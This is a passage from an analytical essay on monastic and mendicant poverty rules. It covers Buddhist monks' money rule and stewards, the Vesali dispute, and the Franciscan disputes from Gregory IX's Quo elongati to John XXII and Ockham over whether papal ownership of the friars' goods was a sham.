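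The precedent is sound for a single shop with a limited stock. A balance at a large online store is more doubtful, because the monk can choose from nearly everything that people buy and nobody can ignore his hint. The balance gives him more control than an ordinary steward does, although he never touches money. Vinaya Class seems to recognise the problem, since it leaves monks to judge whether such cards give access to the pleasures that the Buddha warned about.

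Another set of teaching notes, Vinaya Class' *Money*, describes monasteries with two separate trusts, one that may own only land and property and another that may hold only money. It also covers a monk who inherits money. The executor holds it, and the monk may advise the executor to put it into a particular trust. The monk thus directs a considerable sum without accepting any of it, and his compliance depends heavily on the distinction between advice and an order.

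### The coins at Vesali

The best-known dispute about monks and money took place at Vesali, a city in northern India. According to the canonical account, in theravadan.pages.dev's *Sattasatikakkhandhaka*, it happened a hundred years after the Buddha's death. The city's monks had declared ten lax practices allowable, the last being the acceptance of gold, silver and money. On an observance day they set out a bronze bowl of water and asked lay visitors to put coins in it, saying the Sangha needed supplies.

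A visiting monk named Yasa told the lay people not to give. They gave anyway, and the next morning the monks divided the money equally and offered Yasa a share. When he refused it, they began disciplinary proceedings against him for upsetting the faithful. Yasa defended himself before the lay people by quoting the Buddha on money. He persuaded them, and they called him the only real monk in Vesali.

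He then gathered support from monks elsewhere. A committee of eight, four from each side, took up the case, and an elder named Sabbakami ruled on the ten practices one at a time. He found that money was not allowed, citing the Buddha's ruling in Upananda's case. Seven hundred monks attended the assembly.

The account comes from the canon of a school that agrees with Yasa, so it is hardly neutral. If it is roughly accurate, the monks of Vesali asked for coins and shared them out, without naming a steward or leaving the money in the donors' ownership, so they weren't using a loophole. Their only concession to the rule was to collect in the name of the community, and it was nominal because they divided the coins equally among themselves the next morning.

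Yasa's objection makes more sense if the rule is there to keep monks from owning and handling money. It would make little sense if all that mattered were what the monks ended up with, because they might have bought the same supplies through a steward without breaking the rule.

### Endowments lent at interest

The code of another Buddhist school, the Mulasarvastivada, gave monastic communities a much larger role in finance. *Doing business for the Lord* (Schopen, 1994) translates the relevant passage. In the passage, wealthy families at Vesali had built monasteries six or seven storeys high. The buildings kept falling down, so the donors offered the monks a "perpetuity", a fund whose capital was never to be spent, to pay for building work.

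The monks at first refused the money, citing a rule, but the Buddha told them to accept it for the community. They put it in a storeroom and left it there. When the donors asked why there was no building work, the monks replied that they had no money, since they could not spend a perpetuity. The donors explained that the monks were supposed to lend it at interest. The monks cited a rule against that too, and the Buddha again permitted it for the community's sake.

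The debts were hard to collect. The monks lent first to the donors, who quarrelled when repayment came due and asked, "How is it that disputes have arisen from our own wealth?" Rich borrowers relied on powerful friends and didn't pay, while poor borrowers had no means to pay. Finally the Buddha required the monks to take a pledge worth twice the loan and to draw up a sealed contract before witnesses. The contract had to record the date, the borrower, the property, the interest and the names of two monastic officers. A devout layman kept the pledge.

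In the Theravada arrangement, a robe fund stays with a steward and belongs to a donor, whereas this perpetuity belonged to the community and the monks lent it out. Each monk may still have kept within the limit on his own holdings, but only because the code did not count the community's wealth as his. The monks also took on some burdens that the robe-fund rule spares them, including quarrels with donors and chasing bad debts.

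The separation between a monk and the community's wealth wasn't complete either. Schopen quotes another passage from the same code in which the Buddha tells the monks to divide the estate of the dead monk Upananda. They sell his goods and share the proceeds. The code also covers written debts owed to a dead monk. Monks divide the proceeds of those they can collect quickly and put the others in the community's storeroom as common property.

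Schopen warns that a passage like the one about the sale can't show that Indian monks did such things, only that the code's authors thought they should, or hoped they would. The same caution applies to the passage about loans. But the authors' interest in finance extended beyond a few stories. An abstract of Schopen's later work, from the Glorisun Global Network, adds written wills and organised fund drives to their methods. They also authorised monks to engage in a range of businesses, with rules for selling rice below the market price, dealing in expensive cloth and providing hospice care.

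### Temple money in Thailand

Several of Thailand's monks, who follow the Theravada code, have recently been at the centre of financial scandals. *Thailand’s Monkhood in Crisis as Scandals Erode Sacred Trust* (Tomas, 2025) described a loss of public trust in the monkhood. In September 2026, *Thailand's CIB Uncovers Disgraced Abbot's Millions* (Tomas, 2026) reported on an investigation by anti-corruption authorities into the finances of an abbot at a famous historical temple in Ayutthaya.

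On 2 July 2026 a Thai court sentenced the former head of the monkhood in Phichit province to 12 years in prison for embezzling 3 million baht (about $92,000) and ordered him to repay it. People had donated the money for a Buddhist university and religious projects, according to Российская газета's *Высокопоставленный тайский монах приговорен к 12 годам тюрьмы за коррупцию* (2026), which cites the Bangkok Post.

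Embezzlement is a crime and not a loophole, so the case is not evidence that an honest monk with a steward is evading the money rule. But the protocol is supposed to keep funds out of a monk's control, whether donors give them for his robes or for a building. A monk who could embezzle 3 million baht must already have had some control over it, so the separation had failed before the theft.

Large temple funds also lack one of the protections in the original procedure. Under the robe-fund rule, a single donor gives money for one robe, and the monk tells the donor if the robe never arrives. Thanissaro accepts that this can't work in the same way when a steward holds money pooled from many donors, and would require the monk to inform only one of them. A donor who puts a small banknote in a temple's collection box is unlikely to hear what became of it.

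## Franciscan friars and the owners of what they used

The Buddhist communities that lent out perpetuities owned their wealth collectively. Francis of Assisi founded the Franciscans, or Friars Minor, early in the thirteenth century, and by 1230 they could own nothing, either individually or as a body. They still preached, studied and built churches across Europe, so other people had to own the many things they used.

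### Two limits in the Rule of 1223

Pope Honorius III confirmed the order's Rule, a short text in twelve chapters, in November 1223. Capdox's *Second Rule of the Friars Minor* gives it in English. The fourth chapter forbids the friars to receive coins or money in any form, "either personally or through intermediaries". Under the sixth, they may make nothing their own, "neither house, nor place, nor anything at all". A friar who works may take his pay in things that he and his brothers need, but not in coin, and otherwise he begs.

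Both limits are indexical, since they apply only to the friars, but only the limit on money mentions dependents. Under its words "through intermediaries", money counts as the friars' when someone takes it for them, much as it does under "have someone else take it" in the Buddhist rule. Friars could therefore live in a patron's house without obviously breaching the limit on property, but if a patron kept a purse for them, they might well breach the limit on money. Later popes therefore dealt with houses by finding an owner for them, and with money by arguing about whose agent was holding it.

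In its one concession, the Rule lets the ministers and custodians who governed the order's provinces and districts use "spiritual friends" to provide for the sick and clothe the other friars, as long as the friars still receive no money. The Rule doesn't explain how a friend could buy medicine for a sick friar without acting as an intermediary.

Francis seems to have expected arguments over such questions. In 1226, the year he died, he commanded the friars in *The Testament of St Francis* not to gloss the Rule by saying of its words, "Let them be understood in this way." He also forbade them to ask the papal court for letters, whether for a church or another place or for protection from persecution. They could accept churches and dwellings only if these suited the poverty they had promised, and they were always to live there as guests.

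### Gregory IX and the donor's agent

Within a few years the order had thousands of members, with houses to maintain. Devery's *A detailed summary of Quo elongati* summarizes the historian Felice Accrocca's account of the difficulties. The friars in England worried about debt from the beginning. When their first provincial minister was shown how much the London house had spent, he threw the accounts on the ground and slapped his own face. According to a later chronicle, the head of the order carried the Rule around, insisting that it was clear and that everyone could observe it to the letter. The general chapter, the order's governing assembly, nevertheless sent a delegation in 1230 to ask the pope what the Rule meant.

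Pope Gregory IX had been a friend of Francis while still a cardinal and had supported him as he wrote the Rule. In *Quo elongati*, Gregory began by releasing the friars from the Testament. He reasoned that Francis could not impose it on them without their consent, especially that of the ministers, and could not bind the next head of the order, because an equal has no authority over an equal. This also freed Gregory from the Testament's ban on glosses, so he could write a gloss on the Rule.

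The friars had asked whether they could introduce trustworthy lay people to donors and later, when the friars were in need, turn to those lay people, knowing that they had accepted money in the donors' name. Gregory allowed it. When the friars wanted to buy something necessary, or to pay for something they had already bought, they could present someone to the donor who would make the payment. This could be the seller's agent or another person, unless the donor preferred to pay directly or through his own agent.

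Gregory then ruled that the person the friars present is not their agent, even if they chose him. He is the agent of the donor on whose authority he pays, or of the seller who receives the payment. He should pay promptly so that he doesn't keep holding the money. If the friars have other immediate needs, he may leave money for these with a spiritual friend, who spends it as the needs arise.

The ruling is natural enough in simple cases. Suppose a friar needs a cloak and a donor gives the money for it to the draper's assistant. The assistant works for the draper, so the friar has received a cloak and nobody has received money on his behalf. The ruling is less natural if the friar asks the donor to leave the money with the friar's cousin until winter. On Gregory's view the cousin is the donor's agent, although he may never have met the donor and knows he is helping the friar. For Gregory, whose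 money it was depended on who authorized the agent to pay, not on who chose him.

Accrocca calls the solution "grasping at straws" to save the letter of the text. He also thinks the problem was real, because a large order could not avoid money and the Rule plainly forbade it. Gregory could not simply repeat the Rule's words, and he did not intend to ignore them.

Gregory ruled that the friars owned nothing, individually or in common, which was stricter than some of them had hoped. A few people had begun to claim that the order's movable goods belonged to the friars in common, as a monastery's goods belonged to its monks. Under the ruling, the friars could use books and equipment, but they needed permission from the cardinal who supervised the order to sell them to outsiders. Their houses continued to belong to whoever already owned them.

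### How the pope became the owner

Donors were unreliable owners because they could die, quarrel or change their minds. Innocent IV's declaration of 1245, *Ordinem vestrum*, gave the friars' houses and books a more dependable owner, the pope's Church. Devery's *A detailed summary of Ordinem vestrum*, drawing on Accrocca's work, explains that the declaration changed Gregory's scheme so that property passed straight to the Roman Church unless the donor expressly kept it. The declaration also extended the controls on selling and exchanging goods to cover houses and places.

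Innocent relaxed the rules on money at the same time. Gregory had allowed agents to pay for what was necessary, and Innocent added whatever was "useful". An agent no longer had to get rid of the money promptly. He could keep what was left after a purchase and spend it on other things for the friars, or move it to another person or place. Accrocca agrees that allowing useful things was a kind of revolution in the idea of absolute poverty.

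Two years later Innocent went further. A parchment of 19 August 1247, which the University of Pennsylvania catalogues as *Innocent IV privilege*, gives Franciscans the power to elect procurators to administer the assets of their convent. A procurator is someone with legal authority to manage another person's affairs. The Church owned the assets, but the friars now had a good deal of control over them, because they were in effect choosing who would manage the pope's property for the friars' benefit.

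Some friars thought this went too far. In a general chapter, the English minister William of Nottingham and two allies argued against the privilege of receiving money through procurators. They won, although a chronicler says that almost the entire chapter opposed them. The chapter gave up the privilege and suspended Innocent's declaration wherever it was laxer than Gregory's. Accrocca dates the decision to the chapter at Metz in 1254. The friars gave up a more generous arrangement than the one they kept, which suggests that they weren't merely looking for a way around the Rule. But the size of the opposition suggests that many of them would have been happy to keep the privilege.

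The popes relied partly on the friars' own claims about what they needed. Pili da Fano's *Short Discourse Concerning the Observance of the Vow of Minoric Poverty* (1536) reports the opinion of John Pecham, a thirteenth-century Franciscan theologian, that popes granted privileges such as procurators because the friars pressed them and claimed urgent need. The popes replied, in effect, "If the situation is as you say it is, let it be so," and left the matter to the friars' consciences.

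Friars of the strict party also worried that each concession would lead to another. Angelo Clareno discusses this danger in a commentary on the Rule that the Order of Friars Minor Capuchin has published in English, using the example of a privilege about admitting new friars. If the order can get a dispensation from one article because it would be clearly useful, he writes, a friar who sees a clear necessity can ask for a dispensation from another.

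In August 1279 a third pope, Nicholas III, tried to settle the matter for good. In *Exiit qui seminat* (English translation 1996), he took for himself and the Roman Church the lordship (*dominium*) of all the books and other movable goods that the friars could lawfully use. In medieval law, lordship meant ownership and included the right to claim a thing in court. He also took the lordship of places that people had bought for the friars with alms, or had given to them without keeping any rights over them.

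Nicholas argued that the friars could acquire nothing, individually or in common, and that anyone who gives them something for God's sake probably means to part with it completely. He concluded that the gift therefore needed a new owner, and that nobody was more suitable than the pope to receive it in God's place. He compared the friars to a son who acquires things for his father, a slave for his master and a monk for his monastery.

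If a donor lends the friars a house but keeps ownership of it, they must leave willingly if he changes his mind. If they need to sell a book or some other movable thing that belongs to the Church, a procurator takes the money and spends it on something they may use. Under Nicholas's rules, the Holy See or the supervising cardinal, rather than the friars, appoints this procurator. The arrangement also required each new pope to keep owning what the friars used, and in 1322 John XXII refused to keep owning most of it.

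Nicholas confirmed that Francis's Testament, with its ban on glosses, did not bind the friars. He then forbade anyone, on pain of excommunication, to gloss his own declaration except to explain its words and grammar.

### Five relations to a thing

*Exiit* names five relations a person can have to a thing. Nicholas doesn't define them all, but they have fairly settled meanings in Roman law. These are easy to see with a house.

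| Relation | What it means for a house |
|---|---|
| Ownership | You can sell the house, give it away and claim it in court |
| Possession | You hold the house as your own, and the law protects you against anyone who tries to turn you out |
| Usufruct | You have a right to live in someone else's house, or to let it and keep the rent |
| Right of using | You have a right to live in someone else's house, but not to let it for profit |
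| Simple use of fact | You live in the house because the owner permits it, with no right to stay |

Nicholas held that human life can do without ownership, possession, usufruct and the right of using, but not without simple use of fact. Everyone has to eat and wear clothes, so no vow can exclude the use of what is necessary to live. The friars had therefore given up the first four and kept only simple use.

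The difference between the last two relations appears when the owner wants the house back. Someone with a right of using can go to court to stay, but a friar has no case and has to leave. While the permission lasts, the two may live in the same way.

The list carefully distinguishes kinds of legal right, but none of its five relations corresponds to benefit, which the friars kept along with simple use.

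Nicholas answered two objections to the scheme. One was that people who renounce everything endanger their own lives, as suicides do. He replied that the friars could live on what others offered them, what they begged and what they earned by working. If these failed, he said, they could take what they needed to survive, as anyone may, because extreme necessity is exempt from every law.

The other objection came from Roman law, which did not allow use or usufruct to be separated from ownership forever, because ownership would be pointless if the owner could never use the thing. Nicholas replied that the lawmakers had been thinking only of worldly advantage. In his view, an owner who lets poor friars use his property gains merit with God, so his ownership is useful to him even if he gets nothing else from it.

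### One gift of money

Pope Nicholas had accepted lordship only of things the friars could lawfully use, which excluded coins, so the pope did not own money given for the friars. That money had to remain somebody else's until it was spent on something they could use. For example, a merchant in Genoa might give ten pounds so that the friars there could have a Bible copied in Paris.

The friars may not borrow the ten pounds in advance, because a loan would oblige them to repay it. If a copyist has already done the work, they may tell him that they intend to do their best to find someone to pay him, but they may not bind themselves to do so.

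Ideally, the merchant pays the copyist himself or picks someone to do so. If he cannot or will not find someone, for instance because he is about to leave or knows nobody he trusts, the friars may suggest a person. Either way, the merchant keeps the lordship and possession of the ten pounds, and he can recall the money until someone spends it on the Bible. Because the money may pass through several hands between Genoa and Paris, the friars should explain all this to him at the start, so that each holder acts with his consent even if he never learns their names.

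If the man holding the money in Paris does nothing, the friars may tell him what they need and ask him to pay. They may also urge him to act faithfully and to think of the salvation of his soul. But they may not manage the money, and they may not sue him or threaten to, however he behaves. If he falls ill or refuses to act, they may name a substitute or go back to the merchant.

A friar's position is close to that of a Buddhist monk with a robe fund, who may state his need but not give orders. Nicholas sets no limit on the number of reminders, and he lets the friars exhort the holder of the money, which goes further than a monk's standing in silence. In both arrangements the person who benefits cannot enforce anything, which lowers *r*, the probability in the earlier worked example that the dependent achieves the aim. If the man in Paris keeps the ten pounds, he has wronged the merchant,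 and the friars do not get a Bible.

If the Bible costs only eight pounds, the friars may ask the merchant to let them use the other two for something else they need. If he refuses, he gets the two pounds back. The friars may not knowingly let him give more than the Bible is likely to cost, which prevents them from building up a reserve from leftover money.

If the merchant dies before anyone pays the copyist, the friars may still ask the holder to spend the money, even if the merchant's heir objects, provided the merchant had said it was for their needs. The friars' prospects are more secure after his death than before it. This fits badly with the idea that the money was the merchant's all along, because an heir would normally inherit both the money and the right to call it back.

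Few donors would have known any of these rules. Nicholas therefore presumed that anyone who sends the friars money without comment means to give it in the permitted way, since nobody would want his gift to fail or to burden the friars' consciences. The silent donor of ten pounds thus keeps lordship over the money until someone spends it. But Nicholas made the opposite presumption about goods. If the merchant had sent a finished Bible without comment, he would have parted with it completely and it would have become the pope's. The two presumptions are hard to reconcile as guesses about what donors want, but both keep lordship away from the friars.

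### A vineyard left in a will

The wording of a gift mattered even more when the donor was dead and nobody could ask him what he meant. If a man left the friars a vineyard to cultivate or a house to let, Nicholas required them to refuse it. If he left the vineyard for someone to sell, with the proceeds going towards the friars' buildings or other needs, they could benefit from the sale under the rules for gifts of money. If his will didn't say how they were to have a gift, Nicholas presumed that he had meant a permitted way.

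As with the cows offered to Buddhist monks, the donor's wording decided whether the friars could accept a bequest, so a lawyer could make a forbidden one permissible by adding a few words. But the two bequests affect the friars' lives differently. A vineyard left for them to cultivate needs managing and brings in income every year, so they depend less on alms. A vineyard left to be sold produces a single sum, which someone else holds and spends on what they need.

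The friars could not sue an heir who refused to hand over a legacy. But Nicholas asked bishops and lay authorities to make sure that heirs carried out the wishes of the dead, and he wanted the law to punish greedy heirs. So although the friars had given up their right to go to court, people who still had that right gave them some protection.

Clement V tightened the rules on wills in *Exivi de paradiso* (1312, English translation 1996). He ruled that friars could not be heirs, because an heir receives the lordship of a thing and not only its use. He also forbade people to get around this by leaving the friars the value of an estate as a legacy instead of naming them as heirs, or by doing the same with any part of the estate large enough to suggest fraud. He ruled out annual revenues as well, since the law counted these as a kind of immovable property.

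### The quarrel over poor use

A friar who owned nothing could still use a great deal. Nicholas had tried to prevent this by allowing the friars only what they needed to live and carry out their duties. They were not to accept things in order to hoard or sell them, or on the pretext of providing for the future. He left the details to their superiors, who could take account of the person, the place and the season.

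The friars disagreed about whether a friar who used more than he needed was breaking his vow or only living less virtuously than he should. The question was urgent because a serious breach of a vow was a mortal sin. Peter John Olivi, a theologian from southern France who died in 1298, was the best-known defender of the view that the vow itself required "poor use". His opponents replied that friars had promised only to give up ownership and keep the Rule's specific restrictions. Beyond that, they argued, friars owed the same moderation as other Christians, though it was fitting for them to practise it more.

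Pili da Fano, writing more than two centuries later for the Capuchins, a Franciscan reform movement, gives perhaps the clearest argument for Olivi's side. If the friars had promised only to own nothing, he says, they could live like the rich and have vineyards and fields, as long as others owned them. He takes this to be plainly false and concludes that the vow must cover use as well. He also quotes Bonaventure, who led the Franciscans from 1257 to 1274, as calling it a profane lie to profess the highest poverty while refusing to go short of anything.

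The conclusion Pili rejects describes the loophole. If Olivi was right, the friars' vow limited what they could use as well as what they could own, so they could not have made a luxury permissible by finding another owner for it. But the argument will persuade only someone who already thinks the vow was meant to make life hard, not merely to keep friars from claiming things as their own.

The other difficulty for Olivi's view is vagueness. A friar can usually tell whether he owns a book, but he can't easily tell how good a dinner has to be before it endangers his soul. Pili gives a test from the earlier Franciscan Hugh of Digne: two things are superfluous if one would be enough, and an expensive thing is excessive if a cheap one would do. The test works quite well for tunics but is less helpful for a preacher's books, because one more book might always improve his sermons.

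Clement V partly agreed with each side. He declared that the friars' profession obliged them to poor use, but only to the restricted uses that the Rule contains, and only as strictly as the Rule binds them to each. Earlier in *Exivi* he had listed passages of the Rule that they should treat as commands, including those that limit them to one tunic with a hood and one without, require cheap clothing and fasting, and forbid them to wear sandals or ride a horse except in case of need.

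This made the obligation much more definite, though not completely so. Clement thought no single standard of cheapness could apply in every country, so he told superiors to judge it by the local price and colour of cloth. He also condemned as presumptuous and rash the claim that either view about poor use was heretical.

### What people told Clement about the friars

*Exivi* also lists many practices that people had reported to the pope. According to these reports, friars sought inheritances, and some convents lived entirely on annual revenues. Friars appeared in court beside their lawyers in cases about worldly goods. They had great vineyards and sold the produce, and at harvest time they stored enough grain and wine that they did not need to beg for the rest of the year. Their buildings looked like the homes of magnates, and some of their churches had more precious furnishings than great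 cathedrals. They accepted horses and weapons at funerals.

The leaders of the order denied that these things, or many of them, took place. They said that they punished anyone they found guilty and that the order had long had strict statutes against such conduct. Clement doesn't say whom he believed, so his list is good evidence of what critics alleged but much weaker evidence of how common the practices were. The order's own early legislation gives the critics some support, at least on buildings. Accrocca describes rules from around 1240 against excess in paintings, windows, columns and the dimensions of buildings, with severe punishments for offenders.

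The friars could have done many of these things without owning anything. A convent could store a year's wine, or worship in a church finer than a cathedral, while the pope held title to every barrel and chalice. So Clement restricted what the friars could do instead of looking for further owners. They had to build modestly, in proportion to their number in the house. They could keep stores only when experience made it very likely that they would otherwise lack necessities, and their superiors had to consult the head of the house and two experienced priests before deciding this. They had to stay out of lawsuits over goods that might come to them, because outsiders who saw them in court would reasonably think they were claiming something as their own.

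Nicholas had said that the friars must not manage money, and Clement spelled out what managing it included. A friar may not order anyone to spend the money or say how to spend it. He may not demand an account of expenses, ask for the money back or have it deposited somewhere. He also may not carry the money box or its key. A friar with the key owns none of the coins inside, but he decides who can get at them, so the ban on carrying it limits his control.

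The friars already had no power to sue an agent who misspent a gift, and the ban on demanding accounts meant they could not ask to see his figures either. Only the donor, or someone acting for him, could do that, and a donor who had left town might not bother.

Clement also forbade the friars to set up collection boxes in churches. Pili concludes that money given in this way belongs to the friars, who are therefore breaking their vow. Someone who leaves a coin on an altar has usually given it up for good, and the pope doesn't own it either, because he accepts ownership only of what the friars may lawfully use. Nicholas's presumption that a silent donor keeps his lordship looks like an attempt to avoid this result, but it is hard to believe of a stranger who drops a coin in a box and walks away.

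Pili reasons in the same way about luxuries. The Church has accepted ownership only of what the friars need, so a silver cup they don't need belongs to the friars who have it. On this reading, the pope's ownership limits what the friars may use, because anything beyond their needs counts as their own and breaks the vow. Nicholas might have objected that friars are incapable of acquiring anything, but that would leave it unclear who owned the cup, and he had taken on the lordship of the friars' goods precisely to prevent such uncertainty.

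## The dispute over whether the friars' poverty was real

Pope John XXII ended the arrangement in 1322 by refusing to be the owner. The dispute had started the year before in Narbonne, where an inquisitor charged a man with heresy for claiming, among other things, that Christ and the apostles had owned nothing, individually or in common. A Franciscan teacher objected that Nicholas III had approved this claim in *Exiit*, and appealed to the pope. This story comes mostly from a chronicle hostile to John, as does the account of a meeting in March 1322 at which he supposedly interrupted Franciscan bishops and accused their order of claiming absolute poverty while taking everything for itself.

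According to Encyclopedia.com's *John XXII, Pope*, John had so far opposed only the most radical Franciscans, four of whom died at the stake. In *Ad conditorem canonum*, a decree of 8 December 1322, he attacked a doctrine that the whole order held.

### John's objections to the pope's title

One objection concerns things that people destroy by using them, such as bread and wine. Roman law defined use as a right to use somebody else's thing while preserving its substance. This is possible with a house, which a tenant can hand back after a year, but not with a loaf that gets eaten. John concluded that use and ownership of consumable things cannot be separated, even briefly, so anyone who lets a friar eat a loaf has given it to him.

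The Church's ban on charging interest gave him a respectable precedent for this reasoning. A later defence of the decree, John XXII's *Quia vir reprobus* (1329, English translation 1996), explains the ban with an argument from the Church father John Chrysostom. A landlord may charge rent because he keeps the house while the tenant gets the benefit of living in it. A moneylender gives up his coins for good and later gets back the same amount, so he has provided no separate benefit to charge for. On this view, money counts as consumable because a person who spends it parts with it.

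John also objected that the pope's ownership brought the Church nothing. The popes let the friars exchange, sell and give away movable goods, which people with only the use of a thing may not do. The Church had never gained any worldly benefit from its title and did not expect to, and nobody had ever meant anyone but the friars to profit. Nicholas had called the friars' use "simple" because it carried no rights. John replied that the word really described the Church's lordship, which brought no benefit, and that lacking such a title made nobody poorer.

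The third objection was about the purpose of poverty. John held that the perfection of a Christian life lies in charity, meaning love of God and neighbour. Giving up property helps because acquiring, keeping and managing goods takes up attention that should go to charity. A person who gives up the title to goods but worries about them just as much gains nothing. John claimed that since *Exiit* the friars had been no less anxious to acquire and keep goods, "in court and otherwise", than they were before it, or than other begging orders that owned things in common.

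According to Kilcullen (1999), in *Ockham's Political Writings*, John decided that the papacy would no longer accept ownership of things people gave to the friars, except for church buildings, vestments and other things for worship. The order itself would own the rest, including the friars' food. The decision also left procurators with little to do in the pope's name, since they couldn't sell a surplus book on his behalf if he didn't own it.

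In November 1323 John XXII's *Cum inter nonnullos* (English translation 1996) declared it heretical to persist in saying that Christ and the apostles had owned nothing even in common, or had no right to use, sell or give away the things that scripture says they had. The friars claimed to be following Christ's example in owning nothing. The papacy had already given up ownership of goods the friars used, and now the pope also rejected their account of Christ's poverty.

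### The friars' defenders

Michael of Cesena, the head of the order, broke with John in 1328 and fled Avignon, where the pope lived, with several companions, including the philosopher William of Ockham. Michael then published an appeal against John's decrees. In *Quia vir reprobus*, John quotes the appeal at length before answering it, and he calls Michael a heretic on nearly every page.

Ockham answered the reply in *The Work of Ninety Days*, which he wrote in three months early in 1332. In it he reports the arguments of "the attackers" without saying which he accepts. Kilcullen thinks it is fair to attribute the book's theory of property to Ockham because he restates the main points in a later book under his own name. But he didn't invent all of it. Lambertini argues in *Francis of Marchia and William of Ockham* that Ockham drew heavily on a work by Francis of Marchia, another friar who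 had fled with Michael.

### Who owns the bread a friar eats

The defenders answered the point about bread mostly with examples. Under Roman law a slave could own nothing, but his master could let him eat. A dinner guest eats his host's food without becoming its owner, because he has no right to take it away and sell it. A monk in another order has renounced all personal property, yet he eats food that belongs to his monastery.

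Michael extended the example of the slave. He said that a master owns a slave while the slave is eating, so there is nothing odd about the master also owning the bread in the slave's mouth. John XXII replied that he had meant that the completed act of eating consumes the bread, not the first bite.

This reply fails because the master can own whatever bread remains until the slave finishes eating, and after that there is none left for anyone to own. John himself says that lordship perishes with the thing consumed, which shows that the master's title ends, not that it first passes to the eater.

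John might have said that a host gives his guests the food itself. He makes a similar point about the tithes in the Old Testament, arguing that God gave the Levites the tithes themselves for their use, not merely the use of them. The Levites could sell their grain to buy other necessities, so they must have owned it. But this reasoning counts against him in the case of the dinner, since a guest cannot sell the food on his plate.

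The argument is even harder to apply to clothes. John counted them as consumable, but Michael pointed out that a tunic isn't used up the first time someone wears it. A borrower may wear a tunic for years and still return it to its owner, though in worse condition. Houses also wear out, only more slowly, so if gradual wear were enough to transfer ownership, a tenant would eventually own the house he rents.

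John's best answer is about the monks. He says that if two people own bread in common and eat it without dividing it, neither becomes the owner of what he eats, because each has eaten common bread. A monk likewise consumes what his community owns, and never apart from that common ownership. But the friars' community had no property, so nobody at the friary table owned the bread, either individually or in common.

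The friars could reply that they belonged to the Church, and that the Church owned the bread. This would justify a friar's eating it but weaken his claim to be poorer than a monk. If he eats as a member of the Church, he is in much the same position as the monk, except that a larger body owns the food. Kilcullen illustrates the difficulty with an imagined business school that claims to live in absolute poverty because all its splendid facilities belong to the university.

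### Permission without a right

Houses and books survive use, so the argument about bread doesn't apply to them. For these, John relied on the broader claim that nobody can use anything justly without some right to use it. If the friars had no right at all in their houses, they were living in them unjustly, and unjust use can hardly be a form of perfection. John XXII's *Quia quorundam* (1324, English translation 1996) applies this claim to things of every kind.

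Michael answered that a person may have permission to use a thing without having a right to use it. John XXII thought there was no real difference between the two. A monk elected abbot of another monastery, for example, has no right to accept until his superior gives him permission, and the permission gives him that right. In the same way, John argued, valid permission to use a house is a right to use it.

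John also argued that a person who uses a thing by permission must use it either justly or unjustly. If the use is unjust, Michael's position fails. If it is just, the person uses the thing by right, since whatever people do justly they do by right. Michael might reply that the use is neither just nor unjust, but John held that no deliberate act can be neutral, because every such act has a purpose and the purpose is either good or bad.

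In reply, *The Work of Ninety Days* accepts that the friar acts justly and distinguishes two kinds of right. A legal right comes from human law, and its holder can defend it in court. A moral right comes from natural law. On this account, everybody originally had a moral right to use anything. People later set up private property, which restricted that right because people have a duty to respect what belongs to others. An owner's permission lifts the restriction for the person who receives it, so the friar can exercise a moral right he already had without acquiring a legal one.

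Roman lawyers called this kind of permission a *precarium*. The owner lets someone use a thing and may take it back at any time, for a good reason or for none, and doing so gives the user no claim in court. For the defenders, this made the friars' use "simple".

John and Ockham were closer on this point than their language suggests. Both believed that a friar with permission slept in his bed justly. John accepted that a person can have a right of using without a right to sue, so he didn't need to claim that the friars could go to court. His right of using looks much like Ockham's moral right. John also discussed Isidore of Seville's remark that crossing another person's field is permissible but not a right, which he took to mean that divine law permits it and human law does not. On that reading, a person can act permissibly without any right under human law, which is close to what the friars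 were saying.

The disagreement was therefore partly about a word, but it was also about history. Ockham's account requires a time when people could use things and nobody owned them. John denied that there had ever been one. He argued from Genesis that God gave Adam lordship over the earth and its animals, and that before God created Eve this lordship must have been Adam's alone, since he had nobody to share it with. Property was then as old as human life and came from God. On this view, God had never intended anyone to live without ownership, so the friars could not present such a life as a return to innocence.

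Kilcullen reports that most theologians before John, including Thomas Aquinas, held that property began with human law, and that later theologians thought Ockham had won the argument. The article *Pope John XXII and the Michaelists* calls John's last reply an often neglected text.

### Two arguments from the popes' own words

John XXII made some better arguments in *Quia quorundam*, where he used earlier popes' rulings against the friars. Gregory IX had said that the order should have the use of its equipment and books, and Innocent IV had said the same of its houses. John argued that an order is an imaginary person, which can hold rights but cannot sleep in a house or read a book, as only individual friars can. He concluded that when the popes gave use to the order, they must have given it a right.

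This is a good argument about what the words imply, but perhaps not about what the popes meant. A host can tell a choir that it may have the use of his barn and mean only that its members may come in and sing, not that the choir has a legal right to stay there.

John also asked how *Exiit* could allow the friars some things and forbid them others if they had no rights in any of them. As a matter of bare fact, a friar can pick up a coin as easily as a loaf, so the difference has to come from a right he has in the loaf and lacks in the coin. The defenders could say that it comes from permission instead, but that reply again depends on whether permission is itself a right.

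John's argument about the act of using was much weaker. He said that nobody can "have" such an act, because it exists only for the instant in which someone performs it. Michael objected that by this logic nobody could ever do anything. John denied that this followed, but he accepted that an owner cannot "have" the use of his own goods in this sense either. The argument therefore cannot show that the friars were secretly owners, because it applies equally to people who own things.

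### What survives for houses and books

Most of John's case does not depend on bread.

| John's argument | Food, drink and money | Houses and books |
|---|---|---|
| Use must leave the thing intact | Applies | Does not apply |
| Ownership cannot stay apart from use forever | Does not arise, because nothing is left to own | Applies |
| The Church gained nothing from its title | Applies | Applies |
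| The friars were as anxious about goods as before | Applies | Applies |
| Just use needs a right | Applies | Applies |

The argument about bread would still have been very damaging if it had worked. A friar can give up a library, but he has to eat, so the order could not have kept its vow for a day. The argument also explains how John could reject the friars' reading of *Exiit* without openly contradicting Nicholas. John said that Nicholas had been thinking only of things that survive use, and that if Nicholas had meant to include food, he had decreed something impossible. John's reading is hard to believe, because Nicholas had defended simple use by pointing out that human life cannot do without it, and food is the obvious example.

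Nicholas had already answered the point about permanent separation by saying that the owner gains merit with God. John doesn't refute this when he says that the Church has had no "temporal" benefit, because merit isn't a temporal benefit. But a pope who no longer believed that owning the friars' goods was meritorious would have had less reason to keep owning them.

Michael objected that if doing without a useless title makes nobody poorer, then Christ gave his followers empty advice when he told them to leave everything. The apostles gave up ownership of their fishing nets but kept the use of them, he said, so the title they gave up was as useless as the one the friars lacked. John replied that Christ had never told the apostles to do without common property. He also doubted that they had given up title to everything, since they still had nets after leaving their boats to follow Jesus, and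 Peter later had a house, a sword and a pair of sandals.

### Three tests for a sham

The arguments about benefit and anxiety raise the question of whether the pope's ownership was a sham, meaning an arrangement described one way on paper but carried out another way in practice. There are at least three ways to test this, and they don't all give the same result for the friars.

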